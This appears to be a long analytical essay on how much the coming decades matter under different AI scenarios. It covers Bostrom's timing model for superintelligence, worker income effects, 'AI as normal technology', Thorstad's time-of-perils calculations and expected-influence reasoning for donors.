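Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines the timing in detail. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it immediately raises life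 expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 percent.

That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent. It would be about 44 percent if they gained the full 1,400 years but discounted the future by 3 percent a year, because most of the extra centuries would count for little.

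People also die while AI is delayed. With 40 years left on average, they have about a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any given year. If the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, a year's delay raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent. That is an improvement of one fortieth, which barely makes up for the deaths, and the best wait in Bostrom's model is eight months. If the risk instead starts at 50 percent, the first year's delay raises the chance of success by a tenth, from 50 to 55 percent. The best wait is then 9.4 years, which lowers the risk to about 19 percent.

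Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system. He therefore suggests developing AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret military projects or become permanent. Old, sick and poor people would generally benefit more from getting AGI earlier than people who are young and comfortable, who have less to lose by waiting.

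In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues for developing AI quickly on similar grounds. He thinks nobody can predict effects over billions of years, so policy should rest on benefits to people alive now. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in those ten years.

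At 170,000 deaths a day, the figure would be closer to 620 million, and AI couldn't save all of them. Barnett's two judgments still hold up if every life counts equally. In a world of eight billion people, one percentage point of extinction risk means about 80 million expected deaths, while AI could prevent at most 62 million deaths in a year of delay. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least 0.8 points. Barnett doubts that delay would cut the risk even that much, since aircraft and anaesthesia became safer through use. But people could learn from accidents with those technologies because the accidents didn't kill everyone.

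### Objections to counting only life-years

Adding up expected years of life makes very different outcomes count as equal. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can also stand for the share of the population that dies. Under his simplest model, killing 97 percent of humanity would then be worthwhile if the other 3 percent gained 1,400 years each, since 3 percent of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40, though few people would accept that trade. In Jones's model, the certain death of a tenth of the population is no better than a 10 percent chance of extinction, and he acknowledges that many people think these risks should count differently.

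Existing people also care about more than how long they live. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic says they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another argues that if earlier generations had followed the paper's reasoning, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. A defender replies that falling birth rates and ordinary spending suggest people care much more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. Bostrom says he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated ethics that deserves separate study.

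In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could opt out of the risk from superintelligence. Häggström thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build it. He suspects that most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1 percent chance of being killed. Nobody has asked people in a way that would settle whether he is right, but the objection doesn't depend on the answer, because people can be entitled to refuse a gamble even if it is good for them.

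### Work and unequal shares

All these calculations use averages, and a rise in the average can leave many people worse off. Suppose two people each start with a consumption of 1, and AI raises the average tenfold. If they share the gains equally, each has 10. If one has 19.5 and the other 0.5, the average is the same, but with utility of −1/*c* the first person's utility rises by 0.95 and the second's falls by 1, so their total utility is slightly lower than before AI. With logarithmic utility, the total would be much higher than before. So a high γ makes extreme growth less valuable and fair distribution more important.

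Workers as a group could gain from AI even if their share of income fell. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) starts from an economy that would grow by 2 percent a year without AI and pay 60 percent of its income to workers. If AI raised growth to 5 percent, workers would earn more in total after ten years than they would have without AI, as long as their share stayed above 45 percent. With 10 percent growth, 28 percent would be enough. But if growth stayed at 2 percent and their share fell to 45 percent, they would earn a quarter less. Even if workers' total income rose, some could lose a lot, such as translators who can't find work while electricians' pay goes up.

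In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that AI only slightly better than people could be worse for workers than AI that is far better. Computing has become so cheap that households spend little on it, even though computers do an enormous number of tasks, and this leaves more money for restaurants, housing and health care. By contrast, a machine that answers phones slightly more cheaply than a person can replace that person without noticeably lowering anyone's bills. But cheap machines help workers only while people are still needed for other work. If AI could do that work too, wages might fall to the cost of running a machine.

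Governments could make up for lost wages. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers support for workers who lose their jobs and changes to how capital is taxed and owned. Such policies need political support, and part of ordinary people's power comes from their work, because they can strike and because governments need their taxes and military service. If machines did the work, people would lose much of this power just as they came to depend on payments from the state. Many would also lose a source of purpose, though Bostrom argues in *Deep Utopia* (2024) that life could still be meaningful without work.

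### Where the gains level off

If γ is 2, a hundredfold rise in consumption brings 99 percent of the benefit that infinite consumption would. The gains from consumption grow without limit only if γ is 1 or less. Medicine can add much more, but ending ageing is a one-time gain that faster progress can't repeat. The possible loss is also limited, since people alive today can lose no more than the rest of their lives and whatever makes those lives good.

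Influence over the far future need not level off in the same way. Making the economy a thousand times larger instead of a hundred times might barely affect a retired nurse, but it could pay for the first probes to other stars or let one country overpower all the others. Whether growth reaches 10 or 30 percent a year could therefore matter a great deal to a longtermist but very little to someone who cares only about people alive today.

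## What the coming decades are worth if AI's effect is ordinary

A middle view of the forecasts gives perhaps a 30 percent chance that by 2050 AI will have mattered only about as much as electricity or the internet. In that case, economic growth would have stayed close to its old rate, and people would still run research, business and government. These decades might still be unusually important, but mostly for reasons other than AI.

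### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a world in which AI's effect is ordinary. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still be important. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did, and think people can stay in control of it without a scientific breakthrough.

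In their account, a new technology passes through four stages. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Better AI directly speeds up only some of this. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently. The need for safety also slows development. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through similar practice and correction, because their mistakes could kill people.

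Whatever AI automates becomes cheap, and people move to work it can't yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results. They cite the sociologist Karen Levy's account of truck drivers, who, besides driving, inspect their vehicles, secure loads, make repairs and deal with customers. Machines will take over highway driving long before they can do all of these other tasks. Narayanan sums up the effect on work as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same" in a set of slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

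AI's effect could be ordinary even if AI keeps improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. AI proofs of famous conjectures are therefore weak evidence against it. Fast adoption in work where mistakes have serious consequences would be much stronger evidence, and in 2025 they knew of no example. AI companies' revenue has grown severalfold since then, but revenue alone doesn't show how much of this high-stakes work AI is doing.

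Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards automated AI research. Their emphasis has changed since 2025, when they thought the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. They report that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote when given open-ended research tasks. They also call AI transformative, by which they mean a general purpose technology with very broad effects, while Karnofsky's use of the word requires a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

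Kapoor and colleagues still expect people and organisations to set the pace, but they don't treat that pace as fixed. For example, AI may soon discover drugs much faster than anyone can test them, a limit that someone who expects superintelligence to cure nearly every disease may overlook and a sceptic may treat as final. They ask whether clinical trials could be faster, for instance if more drugs were tested in computer simulations or if regulators were reformed. How ordinary AI's effect turns out to be therefore depends partly on political choices.

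### What would still be urgent

If AI is a normal technology, the main risk Narayanan and Kapoor see is that people and organisations will use it to advance their own interests. This could lead to greater inequality, mass surveillance, a weaker free press and the decline of democracy. They think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence but are still extremely serious.

Such effects are hard to foresee, even for people who forecast the technology well. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, published a scenario for the years up to 2026. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about AI itself eerily accurate but its predictions about society mostly wrong in direction. For example, few people expected so many users to form attachments to AI companions, and AI had not manipulated elections in the way many had feared.

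Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody has predicted. Kapoor and colleagues call it the most neglected defence against AI risks today. Governments could set up early warning systems, require companies to report AI failures, protect whistleblowers and hire more technical experts. They could also fund research on how criminals actually use AI, since little is known about this. Many of the best defences don't depend on changing the AI model. Email filters stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, and restrictions on dangerous biological materials hinder terrorists whether or not they use a chatbot. Governments have long spent far too little on preventing pandemics, and Narayanan and Kapoor would be glad if fear of AI changed that.

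Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice could backfire if they are wrong about AI. Releasing models for anyone to download prevents a few companies from holding all the power and gives defenders better tools, but nobody could take back a released model that turned out to be uncontrollable. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this conflict and suggest going ahead cautiously while preparing to change course.

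They also refuse to settle the matter by multiplying probabilities by values, because estimates of AI risk don't come from similar past cases or a precise model, and often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to be cautious about any figure for the expected good people can do in these decades. But a government with a limited budget still has to divide it between pandemics and AI safety, and any division reflects some judgment about which risks are worth reducing.

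Their essay leaves out military AI, which they think needs a separate analysis. This is a large omission for judging how decisive these decades are, because a war between great powers could change who leads the world even if AI never speeds up the economy. Surveillance and automated policing could also help a regime last until somebody builds much more capable AI.

### Nuclear war and engineered pathogens

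Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe from misaligned AI speculative, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research might show that it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. Research is unlikely to rule out nuclear war in the same way, because the probability of war depends on how future crises unfold.

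In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. MacAskill points out that almost two thirds of that came from misaligned superintelligence. The remaining risk, from engineered pathogens, nuclear war and everything else, is about 6 percent, which is still about 600 times Ord's estimate of the natural risk. Ordinary AI could raise this remaining risk by helping attackers or lower it by helping defenders.

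A 6 percent risk is reason enough to act, but it doesn't make the present special. MacAskill notes that if the risk will be higher in some later century, that century may matter more. If the risk stays high forever, humanity probably won't have a long future to protect. The period of danger began in 1945, and Sagan's followers expect it to last for centuries. The danger makes these decades unusually important only if it is greater now than it will be in 2150, or easier to reduce.

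### One planet and fast growth

Another reason to think the present is unusual is that everyone lives on one planet, which MacAskill considers important evidence for the hinge of history claim. One reason it matters is Parfit's point that people would be safer on several planets. Civilisation is also small, so a given sum of money is a larger share of all resources than it would be in a civilisation spread across the stars. And one person can reach almost everyone else immediately, whereas a message would take over four years to reach the nearest star and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

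The safety argument is weaker than it looks. Asteroids are the usual example, but the yearly chance of a major collision is about one in 100 million. Astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across and over 95 percent of those larger than one kilometre. Civilisation would probably recover even if a collision destroyed it. MacAskill observes that people invented farming independently in several places, and that a single American coal mine still holds more coal than the world burned between 1770 and 1830. Survivors could use that coal to industrialise again.

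The argument from smallness and easy communication is better, but it covers such a long time that a donor in 2600 might have the same advantages as one in 2030. MacAskill thinks people may live mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, and then within the solar system for longer still. Light crosses the asteroid belt in about an hour, so even people living there could easily influence one another.

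MacAskill considers fast growth the strongest argument that the present is important. As Karnofsky's calculation about the atoms in the galaxy showed, growth of even 2 percent a year can't last another 10,000 years, a small part of humanity's possible future. While fast growth lasts, people discover technologies more quickly, so they are more likely to find the ones that matter most for the long run, such as an especially dangerous weapon.

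If the most influential time has a 10 percent chance of falling in a period of unusually fast growth, it has at least a 10 percent chance of falling within the 10,000 years or so around the present. Spread evenly over those years, that gives any particular thirty years a chance of only 0.03 percent. MacAskill thinks influence could well peak in the next few millennia, but he sees no strong reason to think that people alive now are more influential than those of the next few centuries will be.

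He also suggests that growth is already slowing and could turn negative by the end of this century as populations shrink. A slowdown would weaken the argument from living on one planet, because it would help explain why people might stay on Earth for so long. But it would strengthen the argument from growth, because the fast growth would fit into a much shorter period. If that growth began around 1800 and ends by 2100, the same 10 percent covers only three centuries, and any thirty years within them have about a 1 percent chance.

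Fast change also makes it harder to improve the distant future, because long-term plans become less reliable. MacAskill points out that projects with only long-term benefits are easier to run in a stable world, and that most people neglect such projects. If AI's effect is ordinary, a seed bank or a treaty organisation founded in 2030 is more likely to still be working in 2130.

### What a safer century is worth

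All these arguments assume that reducing the risk of extinction would protect an enormous future. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows that this doesn't follow if the risk is high and stays high.

His basic model, which comes from Ord, assumes that each century people survive is worth *v* and that each carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is

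*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20 percent a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose people can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* without affecting later risks. The chance of survival rises by *f* × *r*. Survival brings this century's value, *v*, plus the value of everything after it, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which add up to *v*/*r*. The expected gain is therefore

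*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

Halving the risk for one century is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent, because the initial level of risk cancels out. When the risk is higher, halving it is more likely to save humanity, but the future humanity can expect once saved is shorter. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one extra century, although in this model humanity could in principle last forever.

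One century still contains billions of lives, and Thorstad doesn't deny that preventing extinction is valuable. He disputes the claim that its value is *astronomical*, which would make it more important than nearly everything else. On this model, someone who expects a large sum of money to reduce the risk by a tiny amount might do more good by spending it on the poor.

Thorstad considers several ways to make the gain larger, but in two of them it stays small when risk is high. If each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth five centuries when the risk is 2 percent, but half a century when it is 20 percent. If people could cut the risk by 10 percent in every future century at once, the gain at a 20 percent risk would be about 0.56 centuries.

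The time of perils can make it much larger. Suppose the risk is 20 percent for *N* centuries and then drops permanently to a low level. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk is then worth the following number of centuries:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

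So the danger has to end soon, and the later risk has to be very low. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20 percent daily chance of dying for one weekend with someone who faces it for a year. The first should do almost anything to survive the weekend, while the second will almost certainly die and might as well enjoy the time left.

If the 6 percent risk per century that remains without superintelligence lasts for three centuries and then falls to 0.1 percent, cutting this century's risk by 10 percent is worth about five centuries. If the risk stays at 6 percent forever, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. The value of a vaccine factory today therefore varies more than fiftyfold depending on whether the risk falls around 2400.

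Even a short time of perils doesn't make the present century more important than the other dangerous ones. Humanity has to survive all of them to reach safety, so if there are *N* dangerous centuries, each with risk *r*, the chance of reaching it is (1 − *r*)^*N*. Cutting the risk in one of those centuries by 10 percent raises that chance by the same amount whichever century it is. Work done now is worth more than work done in the next century only if it is cheaper, has lasting effects, or deals with a greater danger.

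### Whether anything but AI would end the danger

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI ends the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under one entity able to manage every other risk. If AI's effect is ordinary, it won't end the time of perils, at least for now. People who expect lasting safety then have to explain how else it could come about, and why later technologies wouldn't be even more dangerous than today's.

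Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague and tests it on particular virtues. A united humanity would care about everyone's safety, while each country now cares mainly about its own. But India and China each already have more than 15 percent of the world's people. Even a government with only 5 percent would find reducing the risk just twenty times as important if it were responsible for everyone, which he thinks is far too little. This argument isn't conclusive, because results needn't rise in proportion to importance. A defence that is not quite worth funding today might clearly be worth it at twenty times the benefit, and could then remove most of a particular risk.

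A more precise argument comes from the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In the version that Thorstad describes, the risk at a given time is proportional to

*C*^ε / *H*^β,

where *C* is the output of consumer goods, *H* is the output of safety measures, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. If both are 1, doubling consumption while quadrupling safety output halves the risk. Aschenbrenner proves that under various conditions the best use of resources eventually drives the risk towards zero, quickly enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting for billions of years.

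Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for a time of perils, but doubts that it applies to the main dangers. Burning more fuel makes climate change worse, but engineered pathogens become more dangerous because biology advances, however much people consume. Safety research can also create new risks. A machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it, so Ord thinks developing such machines would be a bad idea. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, but every country would prefer to let the others pay for it.

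Settling other planets is the remaining possibility. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, suspects that dealing with one risk after another won't be enough and that humanity needs "a real game-changer" to survive in the long run. If five self-sufficient planets each had an independent 20 percent risk of destruction per century, the chance of losing all five in the same century would be 0.2^5, or about 0.03 percent. Survivors could also resettle the planets that were lost. But adding planets doesn't reduce a danger that reaches all of them. If there were a 1 percent risk per century of a war that destroyed every planet, the risk of losing them all would be at least 1 percent per century, even with a thousand planets.

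Settling other planets would protect best against accidents and diseases, which is encouraging if misaligned superintelligence is no longer the main threat. It would protect less against people who set out to kill everyone. If growth stays at 2 percent, self-sufficient cities on other planets are unlikely within a few decades, so relying on them would also mean several more centuries of danger.

These doubts weaken the case for lasting safety but don't rule it out. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance that risk will fall to 0.1 percent per century after two dangerous centuries, and otherwise expects it to stay at 20 percent, should value a 10 percent cut at about 1.7 centuries. Nearly all of that value comes from the case in which risk falls. This is far above Thorstad's cap of a tenth of a century, but well short of the astronomical values some longtermists have in mind.

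### Slower growth and fewer people

Slow growth would make several of these routes to safety harder. New ideas come from people, and in many countries women already have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children each needed to keep the population steady. If the worldwide average fell to 1.5, each generation would be about 71 percent as large as the one before it, and after ten generations there would be fewer than 300 million people.

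If the same share of people did research and each achieved as much as today, humanity's remaining research would total only 3.5 times what the present generation will do. About 64 percent of it would happen within the next three generations. This is a reason, independent of AI, to think the coming century is unusually important. To develop clean energy, good vaccines and self-sufficient settlements in space, people would have to do most of the work soon.

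A projection over ten generations could easily be wrong, however. Families and cultures that have many children would make up a growing share of the population, and governments might find policies that raise birth rates. Even ordinary AI would help each researcher do more. To make up for a shrinking population, output per researcher would have to rise by about 40 percent per generation, or slightly more than 1 percent a year, which is within the range of gains from past technologies. But new ideas also get harder to find, so steady research output might not be enough to keep growth steady.

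Stagnation could also prolong the danger, because people would keep the nuclear weapons and biological tools they already have but might never develop defences against them. In Thorstad's basic model, a permanent risk of 6 percent a century leaves an expected future of only about sixteen centuries. It is unclear whether Aschenbrenner's route would still work. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* suspected that removing population growth from Aschenbrenner's model would change little, because safety research would still reduce the risk quickly, but had not checked.

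### If advanced AI never arrives

Some longtermists think that never developing advanced AI would itself be a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. If people gave up on advanced AI and lived on Earth much as they do today for another 100,000 years, until a natural disaster killed them, 8 trillion more people would live, at 8 billion per century. That is less than a hundred-billionth of the trillion trillion who might live if humanity settled a small part of the galaxy. Someone who values the future by adding up good lives must consider this outcome nearly as bad as extinction next year.

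The argument depends on whether people could reach the larger future without advanced AI. Its supporters point to ending ageing, managing many dangerous technologies at once and running settlements light-years apart. These may well require machines that can plan and act by themselves, but they might only require more time. If people took 5,000 years to learn how to settle other stars, they would lose very little of a future that lasts a billion years. The argument is much stronger if falling populations bring research to a halt, because people may then never reach that future without advanced AI.

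A long future also gives less reason to hurry than it might seem to. A century's delay uses up only a ten-millionth of a billion-year future. The greater danger is that something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Suppose other risks have a 6 percent chance of doing so each century, advanced AI would end those risks, and building it now has an 80 percent chance of going well. Waiting a century is then better for the long run if it raises that chance above about 85 percent, since 0.94 × 0.85 is roughly 0.8. People who would die during the delay have much stronger reasons to object to it.

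If AI has had only an ordinary effect by 2050, humanity could still reach this future later. Advanced AI might arrive in 2090, or companies might already have built it but hospitals, courts and factories might not yet have adapted. If later generations could lift a moratorium, even that would only postpone the benefits. The absence of AI would make these decades decisive only if something done in them made that absence permanent, such as a ban that no later government could repeal or a collapse from which research never recovered.

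## How uncertainty about AI passes into the value of the coming decades

Nobody knows yet whether AI's effect will be ordinary or transformative, so a donor or a government has to weigh what the coming decades would be worth in each case. They can ask how likely it is that this is the most influential period in history, or how much good people can expect to do during it. The likelihood can be low even when the expected good is high, because a period doesn't have to be the most influential ever to offer excellent opportunities.

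### The chance that this is the most influential period

Let *T* be the claim that by 2050 AI changes the world at least as much as industry did, and *M* the claim that the coming decades are the most influential period in history. The probability of *M* is

P(*M*) = P(*M*|*T*) × P(*T*) + P(*M*|not *T*) × P(not *T*),

where P(*M*|*T*) is the probability of *M* if *T* is true.

Suppose *T* has a 70 percent chance, as in the middle view of the forecasts. Suppose also that *M* has a 40 percent chance if *T* is true and a 2 percent chance if it is false. These last two figures are invented, and they make the probability of *M*

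0.4 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.286,

or about 29 percent. The next table changes one figure at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Figure changed | Values tried | Resulting chance of *M* |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a transformative effect | 45% to 90% | 19% to 36% |
| Chance of *M* if the effect is transformative | 4% to 60% | 3% to 43% |
| Chance of *M* if the effect is ordinary | 0.2% to 5% | 28% to 30% |

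The slow, middle and fast views of AI span a range of 45 to 90 percent, so the disagreement between them changes the answer by only a factor of two. The answer depends much more on how likely a transformative effect is to make this period the most influential. That likelihood depends on whether the results last, whether people can steer them, and whether a later period offers better chances.

Under the formula, someone who gives *M* a 1 percent chance and *T* a 70 percent chance can't put the chance of *M* given *T* above 1.4 percent. They can hold this position consistently if they expect many later revolutions or think that nobody can steer this one. But caution about AI isn't enough to justify it, because they have already accepted that AI will probably transform the world.

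### Expected influence

A donor cares less about whether this period holds the record than about how much good a unit of resources can do in it. Suppose that amount is 1 if AI's effect is ordinary, 5 if it is large (comparable to the Industrial Revolution), and 100 if it is extreme (a century of progress in a decade, or faster). With made-up probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 percent, the expected influence of the period is

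0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 100 = 32.3.

The extreme case contributes 30 of the 32.3 in expected influence, or 93 percent. Yet there is a 70 percent chance that influence will turn out to be 5 or less, so the donor's work on extreme AI will probably look unnecessary in hindsight, even if it was the right choice.

The extreme case can dominate the average even at a much lower probability. If its probability were only about 3 percent, and the other two cases kept the same relative probabilities, it would still account for half of the expected influence. So someone who thinks an extreme effect is unlikely may still have to plan for it.

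Expected influence is about 17 under the slow view's probabilities, 42 under the middle view's and 71 under the fast view's, a fourfold range. Changing the influence assumed for the extreme case has a larger effect. Lowering it from 100 to 10 reduces the original average from 32.3 to 5.3, and raising it to 1,000 increases the average to 302. Forecasters have published many estimates of how likely fast AI progress is, but hardly anyone has tried to measure how much one person could do about it.

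The probability of *M* can also fall to zero without changing the expected influence of the coming decades. If people in 2200 were certain to have twice as much influence as people today, *M* would be false, but the expected influence would still be 32.3.

### How much an early answer would settle

Even if somebody could tell a donor how large AI's effect will be, she wouldn't know exactly how much good she could do. Statisticians separate these two sources of uncertainty by splitting the variance. If *I* is influence and *A* is the size of AI's effect,

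Var(*I*) = Var(E(*I*|*A*)) + E(Var(*I*|*A*)).

The term Var(E(*I*|*A*)) measures how much the average influence varies between an ordinary, a large and an extreme effect. The term E(Var(*I*|*A*)) measures the average uncertainty about influence that remains once the effect is known.

With average influences of 1, 5 and 100, the differences between the cases contribute

0.3 × (1 − 32.3)² + 0.4 × (5 − 32.3)² + 0.3 × (100 − 32.3)² ≈ 1,967.

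If the extreme case's average of 100 comes from an even chance that a unit of resources does 200 units of good or none, this adds 0.3 × 100² = 3,000 to the variance. Learning the size of AI's effect would then remove about 40 percent of the total variance. If the average instead comes from a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 units, learning the size of AI's effect would remove only about 7 percent. In that case, a donor who learned that AI's effect would be extreme would still have a 90 percent chance of being unable to do anything useful about it.

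Removing uncertainty also has no practical value unless it might change what somebody does. Suppose the donor can pay for an AI project that does 1, 5 or 100 units of good, depending on AI's effect, or a vaccine stockpile that always does 10. Without further information she should choose the AI project, with its average of 32.3. If she could learn the effect first, she would buy vaccines unless it was going to be extreme, and her expected good would be

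0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37.

The information is worth 4.7 units. If the stockpile did 30 units of good, the information would be worth 18.7, because the two options would be nearly equal without it. If the stockpile did only half a unit, the information would be worth nothing, since she would choose the AI project whatever she learned.

Two papers from 2022 apply this kind of reasoning to AI safety. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides it between safety research and influence over AI developers. The chance that AGI goes well rises slowly with both at first, then steeply, then slowly again. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the same model to compare two forecasts, with median dates of 2027 and 2039. A funder who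 was nearly certain of the later forecast, and then became convinced of the earlier one, could raise the modelled chance of success by about 40 percent by changing the spending plan. After the opposite change of mind, the gain from changing the plan was about 20 percent. Moving from 40 to 60 percent confidence in one of the forecasts made very little difference.

A funder who already takes seriously both early and late dates for transformative AI gains little from small refinements, while someone who is wrongly certain has much to gain. Cook warns that the results depend on guesses about the inputs.

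A late warning can still help. In Cook and Corlouer's model, six months' notice of AGI raises the chance of success by 36 percent if the funder spends 10 percent of the money in that time. A year's notice raises it by 56 percent if the funder spends 20 percent. These are relative increases, so a 10 percent chance would become 13.6 or 15.6 percent. Both figures assume that the funder recognises the warning and has good projects ready.

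Relying on such a warning would be risky. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that the uncertainty will probably last until the events arrive, when only the bluntest responses will be possible.

### Very small probabilities

A small chance of an enormous benefit can have the same expected value as a large chance of a smaller one. For example, a 0.1 percent chance of an influence of 30,000 adds 30 to the expected total, as does a 30 percent chance of an influence of 100. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky doubted that such a small chance would support the same priorities.

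There are two good reasons for his doubt. Track records can show that a forecaster's 30 percent estimates come true about 30 percent of the time, but nobody has a record that could distinguish a one-in-1,000 chance from a one-in-10,000 chance of something that has never happened. The expected value differs tenfold between the two. Someone who always chooses the option with the highest expected value can also end up pursuing ever less likely outcomes, because it is easy to imagine a payoff large enough to offset any drop in probability.

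The forecasts of AI itself aren't an example of this problem, since even the slow view gives an extreme effect a 15 percent chance. But small probabilities can come in at other steps, particularly when people estimate how long an effect will last. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has modelled this using later events that could cancel the effect of something done today. Suppose such events have a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The effect then lasts about 100 years on average. If their yearly chance is one in a million, it lasts about a million years. Someone who is 99 percent sure of the higher rate should expect the effect to last

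0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,099 years.

Nearly all of that comes from the 1 percent chance that hardly anything will disturb the effect. Tarsney concludes that the case for prioritizing the far future may depend in this way on small chances of enormous payoffs. A donor who thinks an extreme AI effect is quite likely could therefore still be relying on a very small chance that it will go largely undisturbed.

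The chance that one person's contribution changes the outcome may also be tiny, but that person shouldn't necessarily ignore it. Suppose a million people each have a one-in-two-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and at most one of them can succeed. Together they have an even chance of preventing it, but if they all ignored chances below one in a million, nobody would act. So it makes sense to judge a small contribution partly by what the whole effort could achieve, and to be more suspicious when even the whole effort has only a tiny chance of success.

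### Extreme effects may be harder to steer

The figure of 100 for the extreme case assumes that people can do something useful with their chance. Influence depends on how far they can change the outcome as well as on the stakes. If an extreme effect makes the stakes 10,000 times as high as an ordinary one but makes the outcome 100 times as hard to change, influence is 100. If it makes the outcome 10,000 times as hard to change, influence is only 1, and the expected influence of the period becomes

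0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.6.

About 77 percent of this now comes from the case in which AI's effect is comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Someone with these beliefs should mostly prepare for large but manageable change, even though the stakes are greatest in other cases.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) describes conditions that could make very rapid AI progress hard to steer. If AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, governments and most industries would still make little use of AI, and no binding international agreement would cover AI. People concerned about safety might be rich from investments in AI companies but unable to spend most of the money in time. But few people would be working on the problem, and the risk of AI taking over would be higher, so each person might be able to reduce that risk by more.

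Extreme change could also create the political will to control it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that US and Chinese leaders would probably want to slow down an economy that doubled every six months, because it would threaten their positions. Each country could see whether the other was building too many power stations, and could keep to a limit as long as the other did. He is less hopeful about controlling improvements in software, which are much easier to hide.

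### Cluelessness

Even someone who can change the outcome may not know which change would improve it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two forms of this problem. In simple cluelessness, an act could have unforeseeable good or bad effects, but there is no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones. For example, helping someone across the street could delay a driver and change which children are born, but there is no reason to think the change will be for the worse. In complex cluelessness, there are serious reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them.

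Complex cluelessness makes high stakes less useful as a guide to action. Suppose a policy will change the probability of a good future by one percentage point, up or down, and that *q* is the chance that it goes up. If *V* is the difference in value between a good and a bad future, the policy's expected value is

(2*q* − 1) × 0.01 × *V*.

The policy is worth nothing at *q* = 0.5, however large *V* is. If *q* is known only to be between 0.45 and 0.55, the policy is worth between −1 and +1 when *V* is 1,000, and between −1,000 and +1,000 when *V* is a million. A larger *V* widens the range without making it clearer whether the policy is a good idea.

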